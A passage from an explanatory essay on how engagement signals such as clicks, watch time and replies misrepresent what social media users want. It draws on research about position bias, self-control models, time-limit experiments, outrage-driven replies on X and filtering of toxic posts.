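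Trust bias causes a different problem, because people who do see a post may click on it merely for being at the top. Suppose the top post really suits one viewer in ten, but a quarter of the other viewers click on it anyway. Among people who see it, the share who click is

$$0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.325$$

Dividing by the chance of being seen now gives the top post 0.325 and the lower one 0.3, so the worse post again scores higher. To correct this, Agarwal and colleagues also reduce the weight of each click according to how often people click in error at that position. The top post's score then falls to 0.26, which restores the right order, though the score is still too high.

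They fitted their model to search logs from Gmail and Google Drive. Irrelevant results drew far more clicks near the top than lower down, but people seldom passed over a relevant result once they had looked at it. That differs from what Guan and Cutrell saw, perhaps because people searching their own email recognise the message they want. In a live test on Gmail, with about 100 million searches for each method, the new correction raised the share of searches that ended in a click by 0.33% compared with a simpler correction. Counting clicks is a reasonable test when somebody is looking for a particular email, but less so in a feed.

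The correction also works on averages. A company can use it to estimate that 20% of users see the lower post, but not to find out whether the cyclist was one of them. That is enough to improve a ranking for users as a group, but it doesn't make her click on one brake video evidence that she preferred it to another.

### Posts that nobody saw

Suppose a system never shows anyone a certain film about herons. The film has zero chance of being seen and gets zero clicks, so dividing its clicks by that chance gives 0/0, which is undefined. The click record would look the same whether the film would appeal to one viewer in a hundred or to nearly all of them. Better estimates of the effect of position wouldn't help, because there are no clicks to reweight.

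The system can estimate a film's appeal from how people responded to similar films, or it can show the film to some users at random and measure their response. Random showings give some people films that the system predicts they will like less, but without them, an early advantage gained by luck can last. Keane and colleagues warn that a page near the top of a list gets clicks because of its position, and that those clicks help keep it there. They point to partly random rankings as a solution.

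### Clicks on a misleading headline

A user who notices every option can still choose badly, because before she opens an article or video she sees only its headline, snippet or thumbnail. Her click shows at best which of these she preferred.

Joachims and colleagues measured how much this mattered on Google by having judges rate both the snippets and the pages. The preferences they inferred from skipped results matched the snippet ratings 83% of the time and the page ratings 78% of the time. Across their methods, agreement was typically about three percentage points lower for pages, and no individual difference was statistically significant. Schultheiß and colleagues also found no significant difference between their students' ratings of snippets and of the pages behind them. In these experiments, the snippets were fairly good guides to the pages.

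When a Cornell student clicked on one search result, came back and clicked on another, the judges preferred the later result only 47% of the time going by the snippets, about what chance would produce, but 64% of the time going by the pages. Joachims and colleagues suggest that a misleadingly promising snippet may have drawn the first click. The margins of error are about 15 points either way, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, the first click is something like a click on clickbait, and is evidence of a good snippet and a poor page.

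Headlines in a feed are probably worse guides than search snippets. A search engine takes the snippet from the page to match the user's query, and the user has a particular question in mind. A video's thumbnail is closer to an advertisement, and the viewer often has no particular question. Experiments on Google can't show how much these differences matter.

It is hard to warn users effectively. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested a banner saying that the reputation of the sources was unknown. It lowered people's trust in accurate results but not in false ones, which they already distrusted and rarely clicked on. Those false results made blatant claims, such as that Covid was a hoax, whereas clickbait can be accurate, as in the headline "Bridge to close for two years".

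### From clicks to watch time

Another approach is to record what happens after the click, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time in 2012.

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Two videos explain how to replace a brake cable, and a thousand people see the thumbnail of each. One thumbnail has an astonished face and the words "You're doing it wrong". The other shows a brake.

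| | Opened by | Average time watched | Total time watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astonished face | 100 | 20 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
| Brake | 40 | 200 seconds | 8,000 seconds |

The thumbnail with the astonished face gets far more clicks, but the one with the brake gets four times as much watch time. Correcting for position wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the same number of people saw each thumbnail. The viewers who left after 20 seconds had learned what was in the video, and watch time reflects their decision to leave.

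Earlier research on reading time gives this approach some support, but not for every task. Joachims and colleagues cite studies in which people spent longer on news stories that interested them. In another study they cite, on searching for information, reading time varied so much between people and tasks that it didn't indicate whether a document was relevant. A reader may spend only seconds on a relevant page if she finds her answer quickly.

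People also sometimes keep watching when they would rather have stopped. Watch time only builds up on videos people open, so a good video with a dull thumbnail gets very little, and the clearer brake video two screens down gets none from the cyclist.

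## Self-control and time spent: when engagement rises and benefit falls

Watch time measures benefit well only if people stop once they have had enough, and the viewer who started a fourth episode at midnight did not stop. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may want more crisps, or may hope the host will put them out of reach. Refilling the bowl because it is empty could make matters worse. The researchers turned this comparison into a small mathematical model of a visit to a feed.

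### One more video

In the model, a user watches videos one after another and has two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead about what the visit is worth. The impulsive self only reacts to the video that has just played. Four numbers describe the visit:

- $v$ is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the outside option, meaning the value of what the user would otherwise do in the time a video takes.
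- $q$ is the probability, after each video, that the reflective self is still interested.
- $p$ is the probability that a video makes the impulsive self take the next one before the reflective self can decide.

Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the *moreishness* of the videos, meaning their tendency to make a user watch another on impulse, regardless of their value to her. When she feels no such impulse, her reflective self decides whether to stay. Once it loses interest, further videos have no value to it for the rest of the visit.

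While the user's reflective self is interested, she wants the next video anyway, so impulses make no difference. Her prospects after each video are the same as when she arrived, so if the visit was worth starting, it is still worth continuing. Her interest ends after any given video with probability $1-q$, so she wants $1/(1-q)$ videos on average. If that probability is one in five, she wants five videos on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to throw a six. Each video is worth $v$ but uses time worth $W$, so her average net benefit from these videos is $(v-W)/(1-q)$.

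She now wants to leave, but can do so only when a video fails to set off the impulsive self. She watches at least one extra video with probability $p$, at least two with probability $p^2$, and so on, so the average number of extra videos is $p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = p/(1-p)$. The reflective self gains nothing from these extra videos and loses $W$ on each.

Adding the wanted videos to the extra ones gives the expected length of the session and the expected benefit:

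$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open it, and both session length and benefit are zero.

### Two ways to reach ten videos

Suppose a video is worth 3 to the user and her time is worth 1, so $v=3$ and $W=1$.

| | $q$ | $p$ | Videos watched | Benefit |
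|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish videos | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Most moreish feed she will accept | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

A company with the original feed tests two changes. For one group, it ends videos on cliffhangers, which raises $p$ to 5/6. For another, it widens the range of subjects, which keeps people interested for longer and raises $q$ to 0.9. Both groups now watch ten videos instead of five. The cliffhangers have halved the benefit and the wider range has doubled it, but the company can't tell this from session length.

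If the company keeps adding cliffhangers, sessions keep getting longer. At $p = 10/11$ the user watches ten extra videos, and the time she loses to them cancels out everything she gained from the five she wanted. Beyond that point she stops opening the app, and her engagement drops from fifteen videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with heavy users who suddenly go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts. They also prove that if a company can vary only moreishness, sessions are always longest when the user's benefit is zero, because more moreishness lengthens every visit until she gives up on the app.

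Quitting protects users only if they know how a visit will affect them. Suppose $p$ is really 0.95 and the user believes it is 0.9. She expects nine extra videos and a benefit of 1, so she opens the app. On average she will watch nineteen extra videos and end up 9 worse off than if she had stayed away.

### Why good intentions aren't enough

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company cares only about its users' benefit. They want to show that a problem would remain even without the profit motive, though they don't deny that advertising revenue may pull real companies in another direction.

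A well-meaning company can measure how long people stay but has little or no data on how much they benefit. It makes a mistake when it aims for long sessions as a way to serve people who don't always stop when they want to. That aim seems reasonable for users without impulses, because interest that lasts longer produces both longer sessions and more benefit for them. A volunteer who wrote a browser extension to reorder the feed for users would make the same mistake if the extension learned only from what users watch.

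Some other behaviour is more informative. In the model, people with better things to do are the first to stay away from a moreish feed. If sessions get longer after a change but fewer people open the app, the company has reason to suspect moreishness, whereas if both increase, the change has probably helped. The company could also interrupt sessions. Users who still want to watch will carry on after the break, but those there only on impulse may leave. These signs are useful only if the company already suspects that a long session can be a bad one. The number of visitors is also a weaker measure of benefit if people misjudge what they will give up by visiting.

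### Salad and crisps

Maximising engagement doesn't always harm users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for a user than the best one available, it must be more moreish, or hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per video, or both.

A feed can offer low value even to a user with perfect self-control. Suppose the cyclist wants to replace her brake cable and no video is moreish. From one selection she watches five videos, worth 3 each, for a benefit of 10. Another selection spreads the repair over many short instalments, so that $v$ is 1.4 and $q$ is 0.95. She now watches twenty videos on average, and her benefit is $0.4/0.05 = 8$. Each instalment is worth slightly more than her time, so she has no reason to stop, but the shorter series would have served her better. More self-control wouldn't help her, because the company chose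 the longer series.

Engagement is a good guide when no video is very moreish and all of them have roughly the same value. For example, suppose that $W$ is 1, $p$ never exceeds 0.05 and every available feed has an average value between 2.9 and 3.1 per video. If sessions on the best feed last five videos, the user gets a benefit of about 10. By Kleinberg and colleagues' formula, she would lose less than 1.2 of that if a company picked the feed with the longest sessions.

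Moreish videos can also be more valuable, since exciting videos may be both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose $q$ is 0.8 and a video's value rises with its moreishness, so that $v = 3 + p$. As $p$ rises from 0 to about 0.55, the user's benefit grows from 10 to 11.5, because the improvement in the videos outweighs the harm of watching more of them. The benefit then falls, reaching zero at about $p = 0.94$, when she is watching almost twenty videos. Maximising engagement would therefore harm her much more than banning everything moreish, though the ban would also leave her slightly worse off.

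The researchers compare some feeds to crisps and others to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. But a host knows what is in the food, while a company chooses from an enormous and changing stock of videos and mostly can't observe their value to users.

### What the impulsive self enjoys

All these calculations count only the reflective self's benefit. The impulsive self also gets some enjoyment from videos, but Kleinberg and colleagues use that enjoyment only to determine whether the user watches the next one. They say explicitly that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones.

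The results depend heavily on this choice. With $p$ at 5/6, the five extra videos reduce the benefit from 10 to 5 because they count as worthless. If the user's enjoyment of each extra video counted for 1, it would make up for her lost time, and she would be as well off as with the original feed. If it counted for 2, she would be better off with the cliffhangers, with a benefit of 15 instead of 10. Whether that enjoyment should count at all is the same dispute as the one over Joe's cake, and the model assumes without argument that it shouldn't.

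Psychologists also disagree about whether people have two competing systems. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) favour a rival account, which they describe as having the strongest recent support from neuroscience. On this account, a person makes a single valuation at each moment, weighing the expected reward, the effort and what else she could be doing. A feed does well because watching the next video takes almost no effort and a person waiting at a bus stop, for example, has little else to do.

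The formulas could still work after this change if $p$ became the probability that she watches another video after the point at which, by her own earlier judgement, she was finished. But the "reflective self" would then just be the user at an earlier time, and it would still be disputed which of her judgements counts.

### Teaching the feed

The user in this model can only watch or leave, but Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, considers a user who tries to change what the system offers her. Here the reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self determines how long she stays with it. The system offers whatever it predicts will hold her longest.

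In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens for 20 minutes whenever she accepts the singer and for 5 whenever she accepts calm music. If she always accepts both, a system that maximizes listening time will offer only the singer. To change that, she must accept the singer less than a quarter of the time, so that offering the singer brings in less than 5 minutes on average.

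She gives up a little enjoyment each time she refuses the singer. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much patience she needs. Suppose accepting the singer is worth 2 to her, accepting calm music is worth 3, and the system switches to calm music after three refusals. She gives up 6 by refusing. After the switch she gains 1 on every offer, so she needs six more offers to make up the loss. If she looks fewer than nine offers ahead, she does better to accept the singer every time.

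Shirali proves that a threshold of this kind exists in a more general setting and calls it the critical horizon. Users who look far enough ahead can steer the system towards what they want, and the rest end up serving the system's goal. How hard this is also depends on other users, because the system starts with data on its users as a whole. A fan who wants calm music has more trouble standing out if most listeners want the singer.

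Steering is much easier with a signal that takes little effort. Suppose the woman could accept the singer but also press a button that does nothing for her and takes effort, lowering her payoff by 0.5. Three presses would lower it by 1.5 in all, and she would only have to look five offers ahead. The effort makes the signal informative, since a listener who was happy with the singer would have no reason to press the button.

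Shirali cites empirical studies in which people adjust their behaviour to influence their recommendations, but the proofs assume ideal users who plan perfectly and a system that already knows how each type of user behaves. The proofs also show that users who struggle to put later benefits ahead of immediate ones are likely to lose out, because steering a feed takes patience. Those users are probably also the ones who most need to steer their feeds.

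### Limits that people set for themselves

Models can show that long sessions might be bad for people, but not how often they are. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through ads on Facebook and Instagram. The participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

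The economists let a randomly chosen group set optional daily time limits for each app on their phones. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most participants couldn't override a limit on the spot. Over twelve weeks, this group spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less on the six apps than the others did. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits that restricted their use. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' use of the feature.

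Someone who always stops when she means to has no reason to pay for a limit. The participants could also have loosened their limits on any evening, for the following day, but most of them repeatedly left the limits in place. That is better evidence of a settled preference than a single resolution would be.

In a separate randomization, some participants were offered $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the next three weeks, so using the apps less had evidently weakened the habit.

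Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model, but habits make self-control problems worse, because an unplanned hour today makes another more likely tomorrow. Taking both into account, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of the time people spent on the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on their assumptions about how demand and habits work. The participants had also volunteered, and the surveys had walked them through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, so simply adding the feature to a phone would probably have had less effect. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Allcott and colleagues count any use beyond what people would have chosen in advance as a self-control problem.

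People differ widely from these averages. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that roughly 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that treated every long session as a failure of self-control would misjudge many of its users.

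Using an app too much also doesn't mean you would be better off without it. In the brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users. These users resemble the one with $p$ at 5/6, who watches twice as many videos as she wants and still gains 5 by coming. The people paid to cut down found it easier to concentrate, but reported no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

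The brief distinguishes features that people would reject if they chose in advance from features that are simply engaging, and notes that both kinds increase time spent. This distinction is close to the one between raising $p$ and raising $q$, and the economists would like more research on how to tell the two apart.

Participants also didn't fully foresee their own behaviour. Those who had neither limits nor payments underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 4%, even though the surveys had just reminded them how much they had been using the apps. The error is small, but it means people can't be relied on to avoid an app whenever a visit would leave them worse off.

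### Longer than intended

If overuse means spending more time than one planned, people should regret sessions that overran more than sessions that were merely long. Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and asked them about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to spend and how long they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. When the researchers considered both together, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. People reported both the gap and the regret themselves, so someone who was annoyed about a session may have exaggerated how far it overran. But Ahmed and colleagues also cite a much larger study, by Lukoff and colleagues, that supports their finding. Across 86,402 sessions of app use, the length of a session predicted neither how meaningful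 nor how problematic it felt.

A platform's logs record how long a session lasted but not how long the user had planned to stay. The economist Renjie Bao found an unusual case where people's purchases give a clue to their plans.

Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, studied an American app for short dramas. Its most popular series has 80 episodes of about a minute each. The opening episodes are free, and viewers unlock the rest with tokens. The smallest token package costs $4.99 and covers about eight episodes, while the largest costs $29.99 and covers about 82, at roughly 60% of the smallest package's price per episode. A viewer who plans to see the whole series should therefore buy the largest package, and one who buys the smallest presumably means to stop soon. Bao estimated that viewers watched 23 more episodes than they first intended, an increase of 82%, and spent $5.51 more than they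 needed to.

Viewers may have bought small packages to find out whether they liked the series. Bao (2026) tests this in *Just One More Clip*, a later presentation of the work, by calculating what they would have saved by buying a larger package instead. Before episode 40, they would have lost money on average, which fits the idea that they were sensibly trying out the series. Between episodes 40 and 70, when they had seen at least half the series and must have known whether they liked it, the $9.99 package would have saved them between $0.20 and $2.62 on average. These later figures come from fewer than a hundred purchases for every ten episodes, so they support Bao's explanation but don't prove it.

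Bao thinks the short episodes are part of the cause. Temptation extends about 11 minutes ahead on average, according to the abstract of a newer version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each minute of a drama leaves a viewer worse off by 1, but each of the next 11 minutes looks better by 2 than it is. A one-minute episode seems to be worth $-1 + 2 = 1$, so she watches it. When it ends, the next 11 minutes look just as tempting, and she makes the same choice. A 40-minute episode seems to be worth $-40 + 22 = -18$, so she doesn't watch it.

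Bao estimates that the average user of the drama app ended up 25 cents worse off for using it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users would never have opened such an app. Bao instead assumes that people don't foresee how they will be tempted again, so they keep returning to a service that leaves them worse off.

Bao also extends the calculation to TikTok and estimates a loss of $10.2 billion a month in the United States, or more than $120 billion a year. That is about six times what Allcott and colleagues estimated for all American social media users. Short videos have become much more popular since the 2020 experiment, which might explain some of the gap. But Bao presents the TikTok figure as a "fun exercise", and it applies estimates for viewers of serial dramas to people who watch something quite different. The evidence that many people watch more than they planned is considerably stronger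 than any of these estimates of their losses.

### Temptation without a click

Resisting temptation can also be unpleasant, but it adds no time to the logs. In *Temptation to Consume Information*, Roy-Chowdhury (2023) studied this in an online experiment, unrelated to social media, with 662 American adults. Participants could take a $4 bonus, knowing that for a minority of them this would reduce a donation to charity by $15. Nine in ten took it. They then learned that in a second session a day or two later, when it would be too late to change the outcome, they might be able to find out whether their choice had affected the donation. The answer would be in a virtual envelope that cost up to a dollar to open.

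Before the second session, the participants ranked three options: the envelope would open automatically, they would choose whether to open it, or there would be no envelope. About 49% ranked having no envelope first and completed a short, dull task to confirm it. About 16% of all participants were also willing to pay to have no envelope. Roy-Chowdhury then offered half the participants the choice regardless of what they had said. Only 3% of those who had wanted no envelope paid to open it.

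So most of these people could resist the information but still wanted not to be offered it. Roy-Chowdhury concludes that resisting took self-control, and measures how much by how long they took to decide. Those who had been willing to pay more to avoid the offer generally took longer to turn it down.

Other explanations are possible. The slowest group, at about 26 seconds on average, had asked to keep the choice open and had no preference between seeing the information and avoiding it, so they were probably undecided rather than tempted. Some participants also wrote that they wanted to forget a choice they felt bad about, and a person can dislike a reminder without being tempted by the envelope.

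On either reading, many people who turned down the offer would rather not have received it. Kleinberg and colleagues' model doesn't account for this, because it assumes that leaving takes no effort once the reflective self is in charge. Engagement data don't capture it either. If the cyclist sees the demand to ban her from the bridge and makes herself scroll past, the company records no reply, just as it would if the post had bored her.

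## Why people engage with posts that anger them

A cyclist who sees a post demanding that cyclists be banned from a bridge sometimes scrolls past it and sometimes replies. Her replies count in the post's favour, even though she writes them to oppose it. Several teams have measured how people engage with posts they object to. There is much less evidence on whether those people would rather not have seen the posts, which is a harder question to answer.

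### The confrontation effect

People generally avoid information that contradicts their beliefs, yet the threads under political posts are often full of people who disagree with them. In 2024, Daniel Mochon of Tulane University and Janet Schwartz of Duke University published experiments on this puzzle. They use the term *confrontation effect* for people's tendency to engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. They attribute it to outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. In their view, outrage "compels" people to fight back, according to *New article in OBHDP (October 23rd, 2024)*, a summary from the journal that published their paper.

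Dolan (2024), in *The confrontation effect revealed*, describes the experiments in turn:

| | Participants | What they saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facebook users | Ads for or against gun control, Obamacare and President Trump | Opponents clicked and commented more than supporters |
| 2 | 1,001 people online | Tweets for and against vegetarianism | People commented more on the tweet that conflicted with their diet |
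| 3 | 802 people online | Tweets about Covid-19 vaccines | Disagreement raised commenting and lowered interest in the author |
| 4 | Facebook users | Ads about gun control that gave facts or called for action | Calls for action drew more engagement from opponents |
| 5 | 803 people online | Tweets about vaccines or smartphone brands | The effect appeared for vaccines but not for smartphones |
| 6 | 400 people online | Tweets by Joe Biden or Donald Trump | Commenting on an opposing tweet reduced outrage |

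For the Facebook experiments, Mochon and Schwartz bought ads aimed at liberals and at conservatives. Liberals, for instance, engaged more with posts supporting Trump than with posts criticising him. Mochon told Dolan that in some cases people were four times as likely to engage with a post they disagreed with, which is the top of the range and not the typical effect. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* reports that more than 500,000 Americans saw the posts.

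Facebook's software helps decide who within a targeted group sees an ad, so the liberals who saw one post may have differed from the liberals who saw the other. That difference can't explain the result on vegetarianism, because every participant in that experiment saw both tweets. People who ate meat were still more likely to comment on the pro-vegetarian tweet, often with anger or disgust.

### Commenting and following

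In the vaccine experiment, Mochon and Schwartz asked some participants whether they wanted to comment on a tweet and others whether they wanted to see more from the same source. Disagreement made people more likely to comment and less likely to want more. A company that treated every comment as a request for similar posts would therefore show many of these people things they didn't want to see.

Nobody answered both questions, so the people who commented were not the same people who declined to see more. Because the questions were assigned at random, it is still possible to infer something about how many people would do both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in every 100 people would comment on an opposing tweet and 10 in every 100 would ask for more from its author. Even if all 10 would also comment, the other 20 commenters would not ask for more.

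But people can decline to follow an author and still want to argue with them. The cyclist might want to answer the stranger's one claim about her bridge without hearing his views on everything else, or she might worry that following him would look like support. Tulane University gives the example of Kamala Harris's account on X, where many comments seem to come from political opponents who probably wouldn't want to follow her. They may have just reacted to posts that X put in their feeds, but any who went to her account looking for something to attack did want to find it.

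The last experiment is similarly ambiguous. People who could comment on an opposing tweet ended up less outraged than people who could not, which suggests that people comment partly for relief. Commenting was therefore probably better for them than staying silent, but they may still have been worse off than if they had never seen the tweet.

### What X amplifies

Mochon and Schwartz chose the posts in their study. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) instead examines posts from people's own feeds. The study recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a survey on 19 basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition and societal security. A browser extension collected posts from each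 participant's "Following" feed, which shows accounts they had chosen to follow, and from their ranked "For You" feed. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in each post.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used posts from followed accounts to work out which values made a post more likely to reach X's For You feed. X amplified posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and societal security, and held back posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for nature. This could have happened without anyone at X intending it. The researchers point out that a feed ranked by engagement isn't neutral between values, even though the ranking doesn't rely on any explicit set of them.

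To measure how well the amplified values fitted each user's own, Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation. It equals 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For $n$ values without ties, where $d$ is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a user ranks four values in the order caring, nature, tradition, security, and her feed favours them in the order nature, tradition, security, caring. Caring has moved three places and each of the others one, so $\sum d^2 = 9+1+1+1 = 12$ and the rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 72/60 = -0.2$. The feed puts her favourite value last but keeps the other three in her order, so a correlation of this size doesn't mean that a feed reverses the user's ranking.

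The average correlations with users' own values were:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts that X amplified, in a second study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts that users believed X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

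People in both parties followed accounts that fitted their values fairly well, and X then favoured the posts that fitted less well. The mismatch was clear for Democrats in both studies, but for Republicans it was close to zero and changed sign in the second study. Users in both parties also thought the feed suited their values better than it did.

Epstein and colleagues seem to have compared every user's values with a single list of amplified values, estimated from the whole sample. If so, X might rank posts the same way for everyone, and the feed would fit Democrats worse than Republicans simply because Democrats care less about tradition and security.

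### The loop through replies

Stanford HAI reports that the users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. But the correlations show that they mostly liked and reposted content that fit their values. Replies were the only exception, and they made up 6.8% of engagement.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that these few replies could still shape a feed, because X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If each like or repost counts as 1 and each reply as 27, then replies supply about two-thirds of the weighted total:

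$$\frac{0.068 \times 27}{0.068 \times 27 + 0.932 \times 1} \approx 0.66$$

On this account, when a Democrat replies to a post that offends her values, the system predicts that she will reply to similar posts and ranks them higher in her feed, where she replies again. Republicans reply to posts that fit their values slightly better, so this loop should affect them less.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The engagement data included 961 actions with value labels, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the correlations for replies are based on about 65 replies, divided between the two parties. Epstein and colleagues also observed users without changing their feeds, and they say future work must test the mechanism with an experiment and more data.

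In their own results, the posts that drew the most likes, reposts and replies from everybody on X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. X may therefore have amplified such posts because they were popular in general, regardless of a particular Democrat's replies. An experiment could separate the two explanations by ignoring replies when ranking posts for a random group of users. If the loop matters, those users' feeds should come to fit their values better.

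Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has given some support to the idea that angry replies bring people more posts that anger them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that predicted replies were the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get attention. He said X knew that angry replies led to more of it. In July 2026 the company multiplied the value of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and Bier said that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude. Posts compete for places in the feed, so boosting friends' posts pushes down strangers' ragebait. Outsiders can't easily check the size of the fall, and Bier had an interest in saying that X had fixed the problem, though he had less reason to invent the problem itself.

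Even if the loop were proven, it wouldn't show what users wanted to see, because the survey asked what mattered to them in life, not what they wanted to read. A user may care little for tradition and still enjoy a post about a village festival, or care deeply about nature and not want to see another dying reef. Epstein told 404 Media that he would guess many people care about seeing a range of views and engaging across political lines, and that this may not be among the 19 values. Such users would want some of the posts his team counted as a poor fit. Asking users about particular posts is a more direct test of what they want to see, and when Milli and colleagues did so, users were less likely to prefer the political tweets that engagement-based ranking had selected.

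### Six weeks without toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that removed hostile posts to find out how they affect engagement. In the summer of 2022, 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on their computers installed a browser extension that gave every post and comment a toxicity score. The score estimated the share of people who would call it toxic, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make someone leave a discussion.

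For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what people saw and did. Then, for 391 randomly chosen users, it hid everything with a toxicity score above 0.3 for six weeks, while the other 351 saw their feeds as usual. It generally hid a post in less than half a second and closed the gap it left. The economists never told participants what the extension was for. It removed about 7% of the content the platforms served and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

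| Change per user per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −1.3 minutes (9%) | No significant change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Ads delivered | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%) | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | Not measured |

The drop in Twitter ads was only marginally significant. Clicks on ads fell on both Facebook and Twitter, and the economists estimated the lost revenue at about $440 across all users in the experiment. An index combining nine measures of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect that was also only marginally significant when the margin of error was calculated more cautiously.

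Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit, which made up for much of the time they no longer spent on the three platforms. The toxicity of their own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

These results concern a different kind of post than those in Mochon and Schwartz's experiments. The extension would have left up a calm argument against cyclists on the bridge and might have hidden an obscene joke from a friend. People also engaged differently. When the extension hid toxic posts, users opened fewer comment sections, but there was no clear change in how often they liked or posted things. Much of the engagement with toxic posts seems to come from people who want to read the argument, not only from people who join it.

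### Whether users were better off

Users engaged less once the toxic posts had gone. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reject the simple revealed-preference inference that these users must have lost something they wanted. They describe a user who dislikes toxic posts but, once she has seen one, can't resist the comments. More toxic posts would increase her engagement and make her worse off.

A companion paper, *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024), shows when a company would profit from such a user. A company funded by advertising can gain from a harmful post if it makes people spend more time on the platform. A company that charges a subscription has no such incentive, at least if users don't care how many others have joined, because harmful posts reduce what people will pay.

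The economists looked for a gap between engagement and benefit in a separate experiment with 4,120 Americans. Participants practised typing social media posts, then named the lowest payment they would accept to type 100 more. For one group, one of the practice posts declared hatred of Black people, while a second group saw the same sentence about Mondays. A third group saw a crude insult, and a fourth saw a polite version of it. Everyone could click to see the comments under the post, but they weren't paid extra for doing so.

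| | Opened the comments | Payment demanded | Rated entertainment, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful post, compared with the Mondays post | +9.4 points | +$0.62 | 24, against 35 |
| Crude insult, compared with the polite version | +2.8 points, not significant | No difference | 39, against 34 |

The hateful post drew more clicks, yet people wanted a little more money to read others like it, on top of an average of about $13.60. But that difference in payment was no longer significant when the economists left out the pilot participants, or when they included only people who passed every comprehension test. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) have revised the paper several times, and the abstract of the May 2026 revision still reports the engagement results but no longer mentions welfare.

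Filtering people's feeds for six weeks also gave the economists no clear answer. A final survey found no significant effect on these people's well-being or on the price they put on another month with the extension, but only about half of them completed the survey.

In a later experiment, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Surprisingly, symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse, by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of content at random had no such effect, so the cause was probably the loss of toxic content. The main analysis included only 664 of the 1,394 people who had enrolled, though the filter didn't make people noticeably more or less likely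 to drop out.

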